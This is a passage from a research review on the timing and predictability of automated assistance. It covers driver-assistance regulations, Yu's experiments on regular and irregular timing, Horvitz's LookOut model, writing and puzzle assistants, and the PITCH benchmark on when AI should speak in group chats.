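The rules are based on the assumption that advance notice helps drivers. In *Look Who's Talking Now*, Du and colleagues (2019) had 32 people ride in a simulated automated car under four conditions. The car gave no explanation, explained its action beforehand, explained it afterwards, or explained it beforehand and let the person approve or reject the action. People trusted the car more and had a stronger preference for it when it explained its action beforehand. Their anxiety and mental workload didn't differ between conditions.

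This supports giving the information first, but it doesn't isolate the value of advance notice. Someone who hears why the car is about to slow down gets both a warning and a reason, and may trust the car more because of either or both. Trust ratings also don't show whether people could tell when the car would act.

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied surprise more directly, on real roads, in *Encountering Automation Surprise in Everyday Automated Driving*. They drove 20 people twice along a 17-kilometre route near Eindhoven. Each participant sat in the back behind a false steering wheel and watched funny animal videos. A partition hid the human driver, and the researchers asked participants to imagine that the car was driving itself. On one trip, a wristband vibrated for a second shortly before events such as lane changes and roundabouts.

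The car drove without malfunctions or emergencies, but people were still surprised. One participant could not understand why it braked harshly with no car in front. The reason may have been a sudden slowdown scripted near a speed camera. Another participant expected the car to overtake a slow vehicle, and it didn't. The driving may have been acceptable in both cases, but the passengers expected something different.

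The vibration helped some people. One said it would give them time to follow what the car was doing and perhaps take the wheel. Another felt more distracted from the video but also more confident. But a third person spent most of the time watching the road, worried because they had "no idea when the car would warn me". Others found it unnecessary to hear about such simple manoeuvres, and one disliked "the constant report from the car".

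These remarks can't show whether notice reduces surprise. Dong and colleagues analysed the two trips together, and the experimenter triggered the vibrations by hand without exact timing. The vibration was also the same for every event, so it signalled that something would happen but not what. The researchers inferred people's surprises from what they described in the interviews, rather than asking them to list them.

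The participants differed greatly in how much they wanted to follow the driving. They spent between 0.4% and 66% of a trip looking around in glances of more than three seconds, and those who looked around a lot on one trip tended to do so on the other (r = 0.84). One participant who mostly watched the video said they "didn't really have to predict anything". A fixed notice period would probably feel like an interruption to that person and too little to someone who kept watching the road.

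### Who has to be listening

A notice period is only useful if someone notices the warning. For this reason, the 2024 text of Regulation 171 doesn't allow a manoeuvre to start if the system has detected that the driver is disengaged, and it forbids manoeuvres while the car is warning the driver to pay attention. The car checks the driver's eyes and hands, but UNECE acknowledges that this can't directly detect a driver who is looking at the road and thinking about something else.

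Drivers can also turn some signals off. When the car detects a new speed limit below its current maximum speed, it must reduce that maximum automatically. It must alert the driver with a sound or vibration when the limit changes, but the driver may turn this alert off permanently. That option may be sensible for people who find the alert annoying, but it removes one warning that the car is about to slow down.

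Safety experts disagree about whether notice is enough when a car starts manoeuvres by itself and the driver remains responsible for them. In *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*, written for the European Transport Safety Council, Mütze argues for prohibiting system-initiated lane changes in assistance systems until scientists agree that they are safe. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), Norway's representative had reservations about the second series of amendments because more hands-off driving and more system-initiated manoeuvres could bring driver assistance too close to full automation.

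China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier versions before extending them, and Norway's raised a similar question. The chair of the group that drafted the amendments replied that each series added new uses and was not meant to correct safety defects. The chair of the parent working party said safety data from all delegations would be welcome. So the regulations are good evidence that regulators consider advance notice necessary, but much weaker evidence that three seconds is the right amount or that notice prevents crashes.

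These intervals suit people who are already at the controls. A driver watching the road may need only three seconds to check a mirror and take hold of the wheel. Under Regulation 157, the driver may be doing something else but is still in the driver's seat when the ten seconds start. The user of a software agent may be in a meeting or asleep, and a ten-second warning before the agent moves tomorrow's appointments would be useless to them. A driver can also steer back halfway through a lane change, but an agent can't recall an invitation that a colleague has already read. Pilots have passed a course on their aircraft, and 25.1302 is written for crews with that training. Most people who use an agent have had no such course, so behaviour that would be predictable to a qualified crew may still surprise them.

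## The Cambridge experiments on regular and irregular timing

People can pick up a regular rhythm without training. For a doctorate at the University of Cambridge, Guo Yu tested whether such regularity helps them when they take turns with a computer. *Effects of timing on users’ perceived control when interacting with intelligent systems* (Yu, 2019) describes three experiments in which people memorised shapes, listened to beeps and checked an assistant's labels. *Effects of timing on users’ agency during mixed-Initiative interaction* (Yu and Blackwell, 2017) had already reported the first two.

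Yu varied the rhythm of events and kept the content of each task much the same, rather than asking when the software should step in. Pilot surveys and road trials can't separate the effect of the automation's timing from the effect of what it does, because the two change together.

### Four kinds of timing

Each participant worked under four timing conditions, in random order.

| Condition | Shapes | Beeps | Messages to label |
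|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Random intervals around the person's natural clicking pace | Random intervals around a pace the person chose | Random intervals of 2.2 to 6.6 s, averaging 4.4 s |
| Regular | Fixed interval at the natural pace | Fixed interval at the chosen pace | One every 4.4 s |
| Mirrored | Copies the person's last four click intervals | Copies the person's last four click intervals | The time the person took over a recent message, plus 0.5 s |
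| Self-paced | The person clicks for the next shape | The person clicks for the next beep | The person clicks for the next message |

The regular and irregular conditions had the same average pace. If someone's natural pace was one click every 800 milliseconds, the regular condition showed them a new item every 800 milliseconds, and the irregular condition showed them new items at intervals ranging from 400 to 1,200 milliseconds. A difference between these two conditions therefore can't come from average speed. The self-paced condition was also predictable, but people controlled it too, so an advantage in that condition could come from either predictability or control.

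Yu nevertheless treats the four conditions as steps on one scale from irregular to self-paced, and bases the main conclusions on trends along it. For rated control, the trend was strong in all three experiments (F = 50.8, 59.7 and 33.2, each with p < 0.001). But higher ratings in the self-paced condition, where people did control the pace, can produce such a trend even if regular and irregular timing feel alike.

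Yu also compared the conditions in pairs. Four conditions make six pairs, and running six tests raises the risk that one will look significant by chance. Yu therefore counted a difference as significant only if its p-value was below 0.05/6, or about 0.008. Only the comparison of regular with irregular timing bears on predictability.

### What Yu measured

After each condition, participants rated their sense of control by moving a slider between "I was controlling the pace" and "The software was controlling the pace". Feeling in control of the pace is different from being able to predict it. For example, a passenger on a punctual train knows when it will leave but has no control over it.

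Ratings of control can also mislead, since people report more control over a gamble if they start it themselves, even though the odds are the same. Yu therefore added an indirect measure, called intentional binding, to the experiment with beeps. When someone deliberately presses a key and a beep follows, they tend to perceive the press as later than it was and the beep as earlier, so the gap between them seems shorter. If the movement was involuntary, such as a twitch caused by magnetic stimulation of the brain, the gap seems longer. Researchers treat the shortening as a sign that people feel they caused the beep.

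To measure this, participants watch a small clock whose single hand goes round in 2.56 seconds, and report where the hand was when they heard the beep. Yu measured only the shift in the beep, called outcome binding:

$$\text{outcome binding} = \text{average error in the task} - \text{average error for a lone beep}$$

The error is the actual time minus the perceived time. Suppose someone hears lone beeps 20 milliseconds late and the beeps in the task 90 milliseconds late. Their outcome binding is −90 − (−20) = −70 milliseconds. Yu interprets a negative value as a weaker sense of control.

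To report their stress and workload, participants filled in NASA's Task Load Index, which has scales for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, success, effort and frustration. They also rated how relaxed they had felt.

Finally, Yu measured what she calls entrainment, or how closely people's timing followed the system's. One of her measures was the correlation between the intervals separating the system's events and those separating the person's responses. It is high if the person slows down and speeds up when the system does.

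None of these measures records whether participants could predict when the next event would come. Yu varied how predictable the timing was and assumed that participants would notice.

### Remembering shapes

Twenty-two people took part in the first experiment. In each round, a cross appeared in the four corners of a square, one after another, and then a shape appeared in each corner. Participants had to recall which shape had been where. In each condition, they did 30 rounds and so had 120 shapes to recall. Yu told them the study was about how people follow sequences of events and didn't mention timing.

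Regular timing didn't clearly improve recall compared with irregular timing (p = 0.198). Yu had predicted that recall would improve along the scale of conditions, but the trend wasn't significant (p = 0.243). She found a significant trend only after she saw that people did worst in the mirrored condition and moved it to the bottom of the scale. That trend is therefore a hypothesis to test in another experiment.

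People had similar recall in the regular and self-paced conditions (p = 0.550) and reported similar effort (p = 0.686), although they had to click for every item in the self-paced condition.

The experiment can't show whether people matched their timing to a steady beat, because intervals that never change can't be correlated with anything. Participants followed mirrored intervals more closely than irregular ones (t = 7.29, p < 0.001), but the mirrored intervals were copied from their own clicks, so part of the match may come from each person's habitual timing. Habit probably doesn't explain all of it, since the match was also closer than in the self-paced condition (t = 4.66, p < 0.001), where every click was the person's own.

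### Listening to beeps

The same 22 people took part in the second experiment. In each round they heard between seven and ten beeps while watching the clock, then typed in where the hand had been at the last one. They couldn't know which beep would be the last, so in the regular condition they could tell when any further beep would come, but not whether there would be one.

People heard the last beep later, relative to its true time, when the beeps were irregular than when they were regular (t = 3.02, p = 0.007). The t-value and the number of people imply a moderate difference of about 0.64 standard deviations.

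Yu and Blackwell report the same comparison with a different test and get a much stronger result (Z = 4.44, p < 0.001). They report a Z of 6.26 for irregular against self-paced timing. That test can't produce a Z much above 4.1 with one value from each of 22 people. They probably counted several values from each person as if they came from different people, so the dissertation's figures are safer to rely on.

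This result is probably not about control. In the regular and irregular conditions, participants only listened and hadn't pressed anything to cause the beeps, so there was no action for the last beep's perceived time to shift towards. A simpler explanation is that people judge when a sound occurred more accurately if they expect it.

Every round began with four beeps, and in rounds where exactly four more followed, the results for regular and irregular timing did not differ significantly. Yu suggests that expectation may also explain this, since participants may have grouped the beeps in fours and so expected the second group to end when it did. Yu found this pattern only after the experiment and presents it as a prediction to test. If expectation is the right explanation, the clock readings are weak evidence about agency, but they come closer than any of the ratings to measuring whether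 people could foresee the event.

### Checking an assistant that was wrong half the time

For the third experiment, Yu recruited 15 native English speakers and gave them a more realistic task. An online shop was supposedly training an algorithm to recognise customer messages about product delivery. Each message arrived with the algorithm's label, and the participant clicked "Correct" or "Wrong". In fact there was no algorithm, and Yu had assigned the labels at random beforehand.

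The experiments are a rare case in which timing varied while the assistant's accuracy stayed the same. Each condition had 30 messages, 10 about delivery and 20 about other things. Yu mislabeled 5 of the delivery messages and 10 of the others, so 15 of the 30 labels were wrong in every condition. The number of mistakes therefore can't explain any difference between the conditions.

The assistant was wrong half the time, which is no better than chance on a yes-or-no question, so participants had to read every message and decide for themselves. People who could rely on the labels would have less to do when a message arrived, and might mind irregular timing less. Yu also didn't vary the assistant's accuracy, so the experiment can't show how many extra mistakes people would accept in exchange for regular timing.

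People reported less effort with regular timing, but there is no sign that they worked better. The backlog of unlabelled messages was about the same as with irregular timing (p = 0.959). With regular timing, people wrongly rejected slightly more of the assistant's correct labels, though this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.096).

The mirrored condition produced the longest backlog, and participants afterwards called it "a bit weird" or "dumb". The computer followed an exact rule, but Yu hadn't told participants what it was, and each gap depended on something the participant had done several seconds earlier. Yu suggests that people either missed the connection or noticed it and found the copying awkward. If they missed it, they were in the same position as the calendar user whose agent reacts to traffic forecasts without telling them.

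### Less effort, but little more control

The table compares regular with irregular timing in all three experiments. The significant results all favour regular timing, except in the ratings of control, where the second and third experiments found almost no difference. "No overall effect" means that a first test across all four conditions found no significant difference.

| Measure | Shapes (22 people) | Beeps (22 people) | Messages (14 people with usable ratings) |
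|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the pace | Z = 2.02, p = 0.044 | Z = 0.75, p = 0.455 | Z = 0.18, p = 0.861 |
| Effort | Z = 2.23, p = 0.026 | Z = 3.35, p = 0.001 | t = 3.23, p = 0.007 |
| Mental demand | No overall effect | Z = 3.28, p = 0.001 | t = 2.54, p = 0.025 |
| Feeling of success | Z = 0.24, p = 0.808 | Z = 3.17, p = 0.002 | No overall effect |
| System helped rather than challenged | Not reported | Z = 3.53, p < 0.001 | Z = 0.66, p = 0.507 |

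This comparison gives little support to Yu's conclusion that a predictable rhythm preserves the user's sense of control. Yu argues that the threshold of 0.008 is too strict for comparisons planned in advance, and someone interested only in this pair could reasonably use 0.05. The result for shapes would then just pass, but the other two would still be far from passing.

The evidence on effort is better. People reported less effort with regular timing in all three experiments, and in two of them the difference passes even the strict threshold. This fits the theory behind the experiments, that a steady rhythm lets people direct their attention to the moment the next event is due and frees them to think about its content.

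The samples were small, so the weak results for control don't prove that regularity has no effect on it. With 14 people and the strict threshold, a paired test can detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### Regular timing and fast timing

In five experiments with simulated travel and dating websites, Buell and Norton (2011) found that people could prefer a site that made them wait, while showing signs that it was working, to one that returned the same results instantly (*The Labor Illusion*). According to Yu, this held for waits of up to 15 seconds. The finding is an exception to the assumption, which designers have often made, that a computer should respond as fast as possible.

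So a faster answer isn't always a better one. But the finding is about how long people wait and what they see while waiting, not whether they can tell when the wait will end. A progress display may also help them tell that, and Yu suggests it could reduce uncertainty as well as make the result seem more valuable.

In the labelling experiment, participants labelled messages at about the same overall rate in all four conditions (p = 0.375), but they felt much less rushed when they called up each message themselves. They felt about as rushed with regular timing as with irregular timing (p = 0.453). If the aim is to make users feel less rushed, letting them ask for the next item looks more promising than delivering items at regular intervals.

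A real assistant would usually have to slow down to become regular. Suppose it takes two to six seconds to work out a suggestion, and four on average. It can't speed up its slowest suggestions, so it can make every wait equal only by holding each suggestion until the sixth second, which adds two seconds to the average wait. Yu's computer had its shapes and labels ready beforehand, so it could be regular without slowing down. Neither Yu nor Buell and Norton asked people to choose between an assistant that is usually faster and one that is steadier. Showing an estimate of the remaining time might avoid the choice, because the assistant could answer as soon as it was ready and the user would still know roughly when to look.

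### Whether the irregular events also came at bad moments

The irregular condition may have been harder for a reason other than unpredictability. Yu estimated that people needed about 4.4 seconds to read and label a message, but in the irregular condition the next could arrive after 2.2 seconds. Some messages arrived while the person was still busy with the previous one, which is a failure of appropriate timing. The shapes have the same problem, because a short interval leaves less time to memorise each shape.

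It matters less in the beep experiment, which also produced the clearest differences, because the beeps contained nothing to remember. But people still had to note the position of the clock hand at every beep in case that beep was the last, and short intervals may have made that harder.

A fifth condition could have separated the two explanations by keeping the same irregular intervals but adding a countdown to each event. Some events would still come too soon, but people would know when to expect them. If effort fell, the benefit would come from predictable timing.

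The intervals were also much shorter than those of most software agents, averaging roughly one second in the first two experiments and about four in the third. At that speed people can feel a beat, and Yu's theory draws on research into rhythm in music and conversation. Her participants may have been unusually good at feeling a beat, since half of those in the first two experiments and 13 of the 15 in the third had some musical training. People can't feel a beat in an agent that runs once a day at 18:00. They have to remember the time or look it up, so any benefit of a daily schedule would have to come from something other than rhythm.

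## Assistants that calculate when to step in

Some assistants have no schedule that a user could look up, because they work out at each moment whether the user is likely to want help. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research described an early example, LookOut, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999).

LookOut worked with Outlook, Microsoft's e-mail and calendar program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely they were to want their calendar. Horvitz trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, and it kept learning from what each user did.

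If the probability was high, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, which the user could correct and save. If it was moderate, LookOut asked whether the user wanted help, in one version through an animated character that understood spoken answers such as "yeah" and "go away". If it was low, LookOut did nothing unless the user clicked an icon. In *AI as Design Material*, a set of university course slides, Mutlu labels these options "act", "ask" and "wait", and notes that LookOut never became a product.

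### The threshold for acting

Horvitz assigns a value to each of four outcomes, depending on whether the user wants help and whether the program acts. The decision depends on two differences between these values. Let B be the benefit of acting, compared with doing nothing, when the user wants help. Let C be the cost of acting when they don't. If p is the probability that the user wants help, acting is the better choice when

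$$pB - (1-p)C > 0, \quad \text{which means} \quad p > \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

If an unwanted appointment window does three times as much harm as a wanted one does good, then B = 1, C = 3 and the threshold is 0.75. At p = 0.74 the expected gain from acting is −0.04, and at p = 0.76 it is +0.04. Acting makes little difference in either case by the program's calculation, but the user sees a calendar window open only in the second.

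Suppose LookOut gives 0.76 to a message that ends "we should talk next week" and 0.74 to one that ends "we should talk sometime". The user can't see either number, so they can't foresee that only the first message will open the calendar. Explaining the rule wouldn't help much because the user has no way to check p, whereas someone whose agent moves meetings when the traffic forecast worsens can check the forecast. LookOut let users set the threshold, which changes how often it acts but doesn't reveal which messages will exceed it.

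Many messages are presumably far from the threshold. A user could guess that LookOut would react to "Lunch on Thursday at one?" and ignore a newsletter. Horvitz doesn't report how many messages were close to the threshold, so it is unclear how often users would have guessed wrong.

The threshold can also change. Horvitz points out that unwanted help is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else, and less disruptive on a large screen, where a new window covers less of their work. If a large monitor lowers C from 3 to 1, the threshold drops to 0.5, so a message with p = 0.6 would open the calendar there but not on a laptop. This may well improve the timing, but it gives the user one more thing to keep track of.

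Asking first makes the change from doing nothing to acting less abrupt. Suppose a question is worth 0.75 if the user wants help and −0.5 if they don't, while doing nothing is worth 0. The gain is smaller than for acting because the user must answer before getting help, and the loss is smaller because a question is less disruptive than a new window.

| p | Value of acting | Value of asking | Choice if it can't ask | Choice if it can ask |
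|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −2.20 | −0.25 | Wait | Wait |
| 0.74 | −0.04 | 0.43 | Wait | Ask |
| 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.45 | Act | Ask |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.69 | Act | Act |

With these numbers, the program asks when p is between 0.40 and about 0.91. It now treats the messages at 0.74 and 0.76 the same way, opening the calendar only if the user agrees. But the question can still come unexpectedly, as a coding agent's permission prompt can. A rise in p from 0.39 to 0.41 is enough to trigger it.

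### Learning how long to wait

LookOut also had to determine how long to wait before offering help after a user opened a message. Help distracts people who are still reading, but it is less useful if it comes late. Horvitz therefore recorded how long several users spent on a message before they opened the scheduling tools themselves. These times increased with message length along an S-shaped curve, rising slowly for short messages, steeply for medium ones and slowly again for long ones. In the sample Horvitz plots from one user, the times were no more than about ten seconds.

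By default, LookOut used a curve based on these studies. It could also fit a new curve to an individual's habits, or wait for a fixed time the user had chosen.

A user probably couldn't work out the curve by watching LookOut, but they might not need to. If the curve fits them well, LookOut steps in at about the time they would have opened the calendar themselves, and they could learn to expect it then. They could also learn the longest delay, so that once it has passed they know LookOut isn't going to step in.

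This may not work for everyone. The default curve came from other people's habits, so LookOut might keep interrupting a slow reader. In Yu's experiments, people found it odd when a computer copied their own recent timing, although that computer ignored message length. A user who knows the delay exactly, even a fixed one, still can't tell whether LookOut will act at all, because that depends on p. Horvitz reports no test of whether users could anticipate LookOut's actions.

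### Help after a pause or on request

A simpler assistant steps in whenever the user has been idle for a set time. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) compared this with help on request in Rush Hour, a puzzle in which players slide cars around a six-by-six grid to let a red car out.

Luo and colleagues recruited 66 people online and put 22 in each of three groups. One group got no help. People in the Button group clicked when they wanted help and chose how many moves the computer should make. Before each puzzle, people in the Timer group chose an idle time and the number of moves. If they then went that long without selecting or moving a car, the computer made the moves.

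Everyone solved two puzzles alone, to measure their skill, and then five under their group's conditions. They started each puzzle with $3 and lost one cent per second and five cents for each move the computer made, so waiting ten seconds for the timer cost as much as two of the computer's moves. Their bonus was their average remaining budget. The computer always followed a shortest solution, so the groups differed in how they got help but not in its quality.

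The Button and Timer groups did not differ significantly in how far they got, how efficiently they moved or how much money they had left. Both moved more efficiently than the unaided group, which is unsurprising given that the computer's moves were optimal. But neither got further with the puzzles, and the Timer group finished with less money than the unaided group (p = 0.049).

People seemed to like the timer slightly better. On a seven-point scale, the Timer group rated the computer's helpfulness at 5.0, compared with 4.1 in the Button group, and the quality and sufficiency of its help at 4.8, compared with 3.8. Neither difference was significant before adjustment (p = 0.097 and 0.063). Both became significant when Luo and colleagues adjusted for how often people had received help or how far they had got, but not when they adjusted for the money left. Four of their 15 adjusted comparisons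 had p-values below 0.05. The averages favoured the timer in all five categories of question, so the preference may be real, but a comparison of 44 people is weak evidence.

The Timer group could better predict when the computer would act than a LookOut user could predict when an appointment window would appear. Someone who had set the timer to ten seconds knew that the computer would take over after ten idle seconds, and could prevent this by touching a car. One participant liked "being able to customize when it would jump in". But the Button group could also predict when the computer would act, since it did nothing until they clicked. The experiment therefore compared two predictable triggers, and it didn't measure how well people predicted either.

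A long pause was a good sign that someone wanted help with these puzzles. In the Button group, the typical pause before a request was longer than about 92% of the person's pauses during the same puzzle.

### Triggers that writers set for themselves

Writers pause for more varied reasons. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, 2026), 16 employees of a large software company used an experimental text editor for a week and kept diaries. The editor let them create AI "partners" with particular roles, such as finding evidence or challenging an argument.

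For each partner, the writer chose one or more visible triggers: pausing (for five seconds by default), finishing a sentence or selecting text. The writer also described situations in which the partner would be useful, such as when a claim lacked evidence. When a trigger occurred, a language model activated at most two partners whose descriptions fitted the draft. Each appeared beside the text as a small tag that faded after 15 seconds if the writer didn't click it.

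| Trigger | Tags shown | Ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 660 | 64% |
| End of sentence | 295 | 56% |
| Text selected | 145 | 35% |
| All | 1,100 | 58% |

Ignoring a tag took no effort, and the writers rated the timeliness of the help 7.85 out of 10 on average, so the unused tags were probably only a minor nuisance. The difference between triggers is more informative, because someone who selects a passage has probably found something to work on, while someone who stops typing may be stuck or thinking productively.

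In interviews, the writers judged timing more by whether a suggestion matched what they were trying to do than by which event had triggered it. They also noticed when a partner failed to appear. One recalled thinking, "That was a good time for one to like pop in."

These writers could see and set the triggers, but the model's judgement was hidden from them. They turned on all three triggers for 31 of the 54 partners they created, which left the timing mostly to the model. They could expect the partners to leave them alone while they typed without stopping, but they couldn't predict which pauses would produce a tag.

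In *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents*, Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek (2025) gave 14 teams a shared editor for a week, with AI agents that had simpler automatic triggers. The agents could, for example, run a task every five minutes, after two minutes of inactivity or when someone saved the document. In the 13 teams with complete logs, only seven of the 67 tasks had an automatic trigger, and people started tasks by hand 113 times. The result suggests that being able to foresee when an automatic trigger will fire isn't enough to make people choose it, though a week may have been too short for them to want automation.

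### Better moments or easier forecasts

The argument for calculating when to step in is that a simple event often reveals little about whether someone wants help. Microsoft's *Guideline 3* for designers of AI systems reflects this view. It advises them to decide when to act or interrupt "based on the user's current task and environment", for instance by postponing an alert while the user is driving. It also suggests giving users global controls over the system. A design could follow all of this advice and still leave users unable to tell when the system will act. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) tests when AI should speak in a group chat.

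There is some evidence that well-calculated timing helps. Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026), in *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, gave 32 people general-knowledge questions while measuring their mouse movements and the electrical conductance of their skin. A program estimated mental strain from these signals, offered an explanation when the estimate passed a threshold, and adjusted the threshold after each question. In one condition it adjusted the threshold sensibly, for example by lowering it after someone had answered wrongly without help. In a second condition it made the opposite adjustments, and in a third it made random ones.

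People answered 62% of the questions correctly with sensible adjustments, 51% with reversed ones and 55% with random ones. They also accepted help more often with sensible adjustments, about ten times in 20 questions compared with six or seven, so the extra help may explain part of the benefit. The program also had information on how hard each question was and whether each answer was right, which an assistant in ordinary work usually wouldn't have.

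Liu and colleagues hadn't told participants what triggered the help, but people formed expectations anyway. Half described mismatches between when they expected help and when it came. One said, "I was waiting for help but didn't get it." Another felt relaxed in one part of the study "because I knew the AI would help me anyway". Liu and colleagues conclude that consistent timing may matter as much as accurate timing. Participants rated the program as more dependable in the sensible condition. One of the four items on that scale was about predictability, but the reported average combines it with the others, such as how supportive the program was, so it can't show whether the help was easier to foresee.

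A designer might try to include surprise in Horvitz's calculation. As it stands, a welcome action has the same value whether or not the user expected it. Suppose the user can't foresee any of the program's actions, and each one costs an extra amount S because it is a surprise. The threshold becomes

$$p > \frac{C+S}{B+C}.$$

With B = 1, C = 3 and S = 0.2, the threshold for acting rises from 0.75 to 0.80. The program now acts less often, but the user is no better at predicting when it will act. To make its actions less surprising, the program would have to follow a rule the user can apply, or give notice before acting.

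A simple visible trigger provides such a rule, but the assistant will sometimes step in at a bad moment. How often this happens depends on how closely the visible event matches the need for help. It is probably rare in Rush Hour, where people tended to ask for help after unusually long pauses, and more common in writing, where people ignored most of the tags that followed a pause. None of these studies compared calculated timing with a simple visible trigger on the same task, so they don't show how much worse the trigger's timing would be. They also didn't ask people to predict when help would come, so it is a reasonable but untested assumption that a ten-second timer is easier to predict than a hidden probability.

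Users might also learn to predict a calculated trigger if they could practise safely. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting writers preview a partner's likely interventions on a sample passage. LookOut had a similar feature in its manual mode, in which it acted only when the user clicked its icon. It could mark the icon with a red tick whenever it would otherwise have stepped in, and users could point at the icon to see what it would have done. They could compare the ticks with their own guesses for a few weeks before letting LookOut act by itself. But LookOut kept learning from its user, so a message that produced a tick during practice might not lead it to act a few months later.

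## The PITCH test of when AI should speak in a group chat

The writers who spent a week with AI partners judged the timing of a suggestion largely by whether it fitted what they were trying to do, so their ratings can't separate bad timing from an unhelpful suggestion. PITCH, the October 2026 benchmark from *When Should AI Chime In?*, avoids this by choosing the message in advance. The model being tested receives a group conversation and a message containing a useful fact, and decides only when the message should appear.

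### How the researchers collected the judgments

The researchers recruited 89 people, many of them from universities, and put them in groups of two to four. In the first phase, each group chatted by text for 15 to 25 minutes, either discussing a research question or planning a trip or event. One group, for example, had to agree on a three-day itinerary and a budget for each person. The 35 conversations contain 2,194 turns, each a single message from one person.

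In the second phase, participants reread their conversation and wrote factual messages that could have helped, 384 in all. They could use a search tool and an AI drafting assistant. In the third, group members independently marked where they would have wanted each message, or said that it shouldn't appear at all. This gave 1,091 judgments, including those of the people who wrote the messages. In the fourth, participants saw one another's choices and could change their own. When they revisited a judgment, they kept their original choice of best turn 85% of the time.

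A message that begins "as you mentioned earlier" reveals where its author meant to place it, so the researchers had a language model remove such phrases before the test.

Fixing the message in advance also makes the task easier than an agent's real job. People wrote the messages knowing how the conversation had gone, and only 44 of the 1,091 judgments rejected a message outright. A real agent must also decide whether it has anything worth saying, which PITCH hardly tests.

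### One message and three opinions

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe plan a trip in a 50-turn chat. They first mention a museum at turn 12, begin to plan Monday at turn 20 and settle on the museum at turn 27. The task is to choose when the AI should send the message "The museum is closed on Mondays."

Each of them names an *ideal turn*, the one they would most like the message to follow. They also mark an *acceptable window*, from the first turn where the message would be relevant to the last where it would still be useful.

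| Person | Ideal turn | Acceptable window |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 18–26 |
| Ben | 22 | 20–27 |
| Chloe | 22 | 12–24 |

The *unanimous window* contains the turns that everyone accepts, here turns 20 to 24. *Timing drift* is the number of turns between the model's choice and the nearest ideal turn, and it is negative if the model is early. Five possible choices would score as follows.

| Model posts after turn | Someone's ideal turn? | Who accepts it | Timing drift |
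|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | No | Nobody (too early) | −12 |
| 14 | No | Chloe | −6 |
| 22 | Yes | Everyone | 0 |
| 23 | No | Everyone | +1 |
| 30 | No | Nobody (too late) | +8 |

### Deciding live and deciding with hindsight

The PITCH test covered 15 models, most of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 28 configurations. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6, but not the newest ones.

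Each model worked under three conditions. In the live condition, it saw the conversation one turn at a time and answered yes or no at each turn. Its first yes was final. In the second condition, it could see five more turns before deciding whether to insert the message among them. In the third, it read the whole conversation and picked a turn. For comparison, people who hadn't taken part in the conversations also did the live task.

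| Who decided | Someone's ideal turn | Someone's window | Unanimous window, where one exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, whole conversation | 57.8% | 92.7% | 73.3% |
| Models, five extra turns | 22.4% | 52.2% | 27.8% |
| Models, live | 19.0% | 50.5% | 24.2% |
| Outside people, live | 23.7% | 53.7% | 33.2% |
| Random choice of turn | 3.7% | 25.5% | 7.6% |

Most of the models' live mistakes came from posting too early. They posted 46.4% of messages before anyone's window had opened and 1.0% after every window had closed. On average they posted 11 turns before the nearest ideal turn, which helps explain why seeing five more turns made little difference.

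The outside people were also early, in 39.7% of cases. *When Should AI Chime In?* presents them as better than the models, but their lead on ideal turns, 23.7% to 19.0%, may be chance. The paper gives two counts of their placements, 192 and 331, and even with the larger count the margin of error on the 23.7% is about five percentage points. The models' 19.0% is also an average over configurations that ranged from 6.2% to 32.8%, and the best of them, Gemini 3.6 Flash with extended reasoning, scored higher than the outside people.

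Part of the earliness comes from the live task itself. A model that wrongly says no can say yes at the next turn, but a model that wrongly says yes gets no second chance. Suppose a model wrongly says yes 5% of the time at each turn. It has 11 chances to post the museum message before Chloe's window opens at turn 12, so it will post too early with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{11} \approx 0.43.$$

A small error rate at each turn can therefore produce nearly as many early messages as the researchers found, so a model can be early very often without having a strong tendency to interrupt. The errors still matter, because a real agent in a chat faces the same repeated decision and can't unsend a message that people have read.

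Fine-tuned models can have the opposite problem and speak too rarely. *When2Speak* (2026) reports on four models fine-tuned to decide at each turn of a group conversation whether to speak, and to write the reply if so. Their false-interruption rates were below 1%, but they stayed silent on 74% to 79% of the turns where they should have spoken. Speaking too early, the usual failure of prompted models in PITCH, is therefore not a fixed trait of language models.

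### Why the models rarely considered waiting

The researchers used another language model to classify the arguments in 4,349 explanations from the 13 models whose reasoning they could inspect. In 92.8% of the explanations, the only argument was that the message was relevant to the current point in the conversation. In 7.0%, the argument was that this was the right moment. In 0.14%, or about six explanations, the reasoning included whether to wait for a later moment.

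A message can be relevant now but better sent later. Suppose the museum message is worth 0.3 at turn 14, when someone has only mentioned the museum, 1 once the group is planning Monday, and nothing if the group never plans Monday. Waiting is then better if the chance that they will plan Monday is above 30%. A model that checks only whether the message is relevant doesn't compare speaking now with waiting. Neither does Horvitz's threshold, which compares acting only with doing nothing.

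The 0.14% probably understates how often models considered waiting, because the researchers labelled only explanations for a yes. A model that decided to wait would have said no, so its explanation wouldn't be in the sample. The instructions also asked whether to insert the message "now" and didn't mention that a later turn might be better. They did tell the models that conversations averaged about 60 turns, so a model at turn 8 had reason to expect more chances to speak. The researchers haven't yet tested whether explicitly telling models to consider waiting would help.

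Some of the early messages might also have been welcome. Participants marked their preferences after the conversation had ended, so they knew when each topic would come up. If Ana, Ben and Chloe had learned at turn 8 that the museum closes on Mondays, they might have planned the visit for Sunday from the start. PITCH replays a fixed transcript, so it can't show how a message would have changed the conversation or how people would have answered it. In *Having Lunch Now* (2025), 12 graduate students used a live coaching agent, also called PITCH, for two weeks, and they sometimes ignored its prompts or refused advice that didn't suit how they worked.

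### How far people agreed

Participants often disagreed about the best turn. Everyone in the group chose the same turn for only 30% of messages. For 54%, all the choices were within two turns of one another, but for about a tenth of messages, the earliest and latest choices were 19 or more turns apart. Some messages have more than one good place in the conversation. For example, people put a snack suggestion either where the group first talked about food or where the subject came up again much later.

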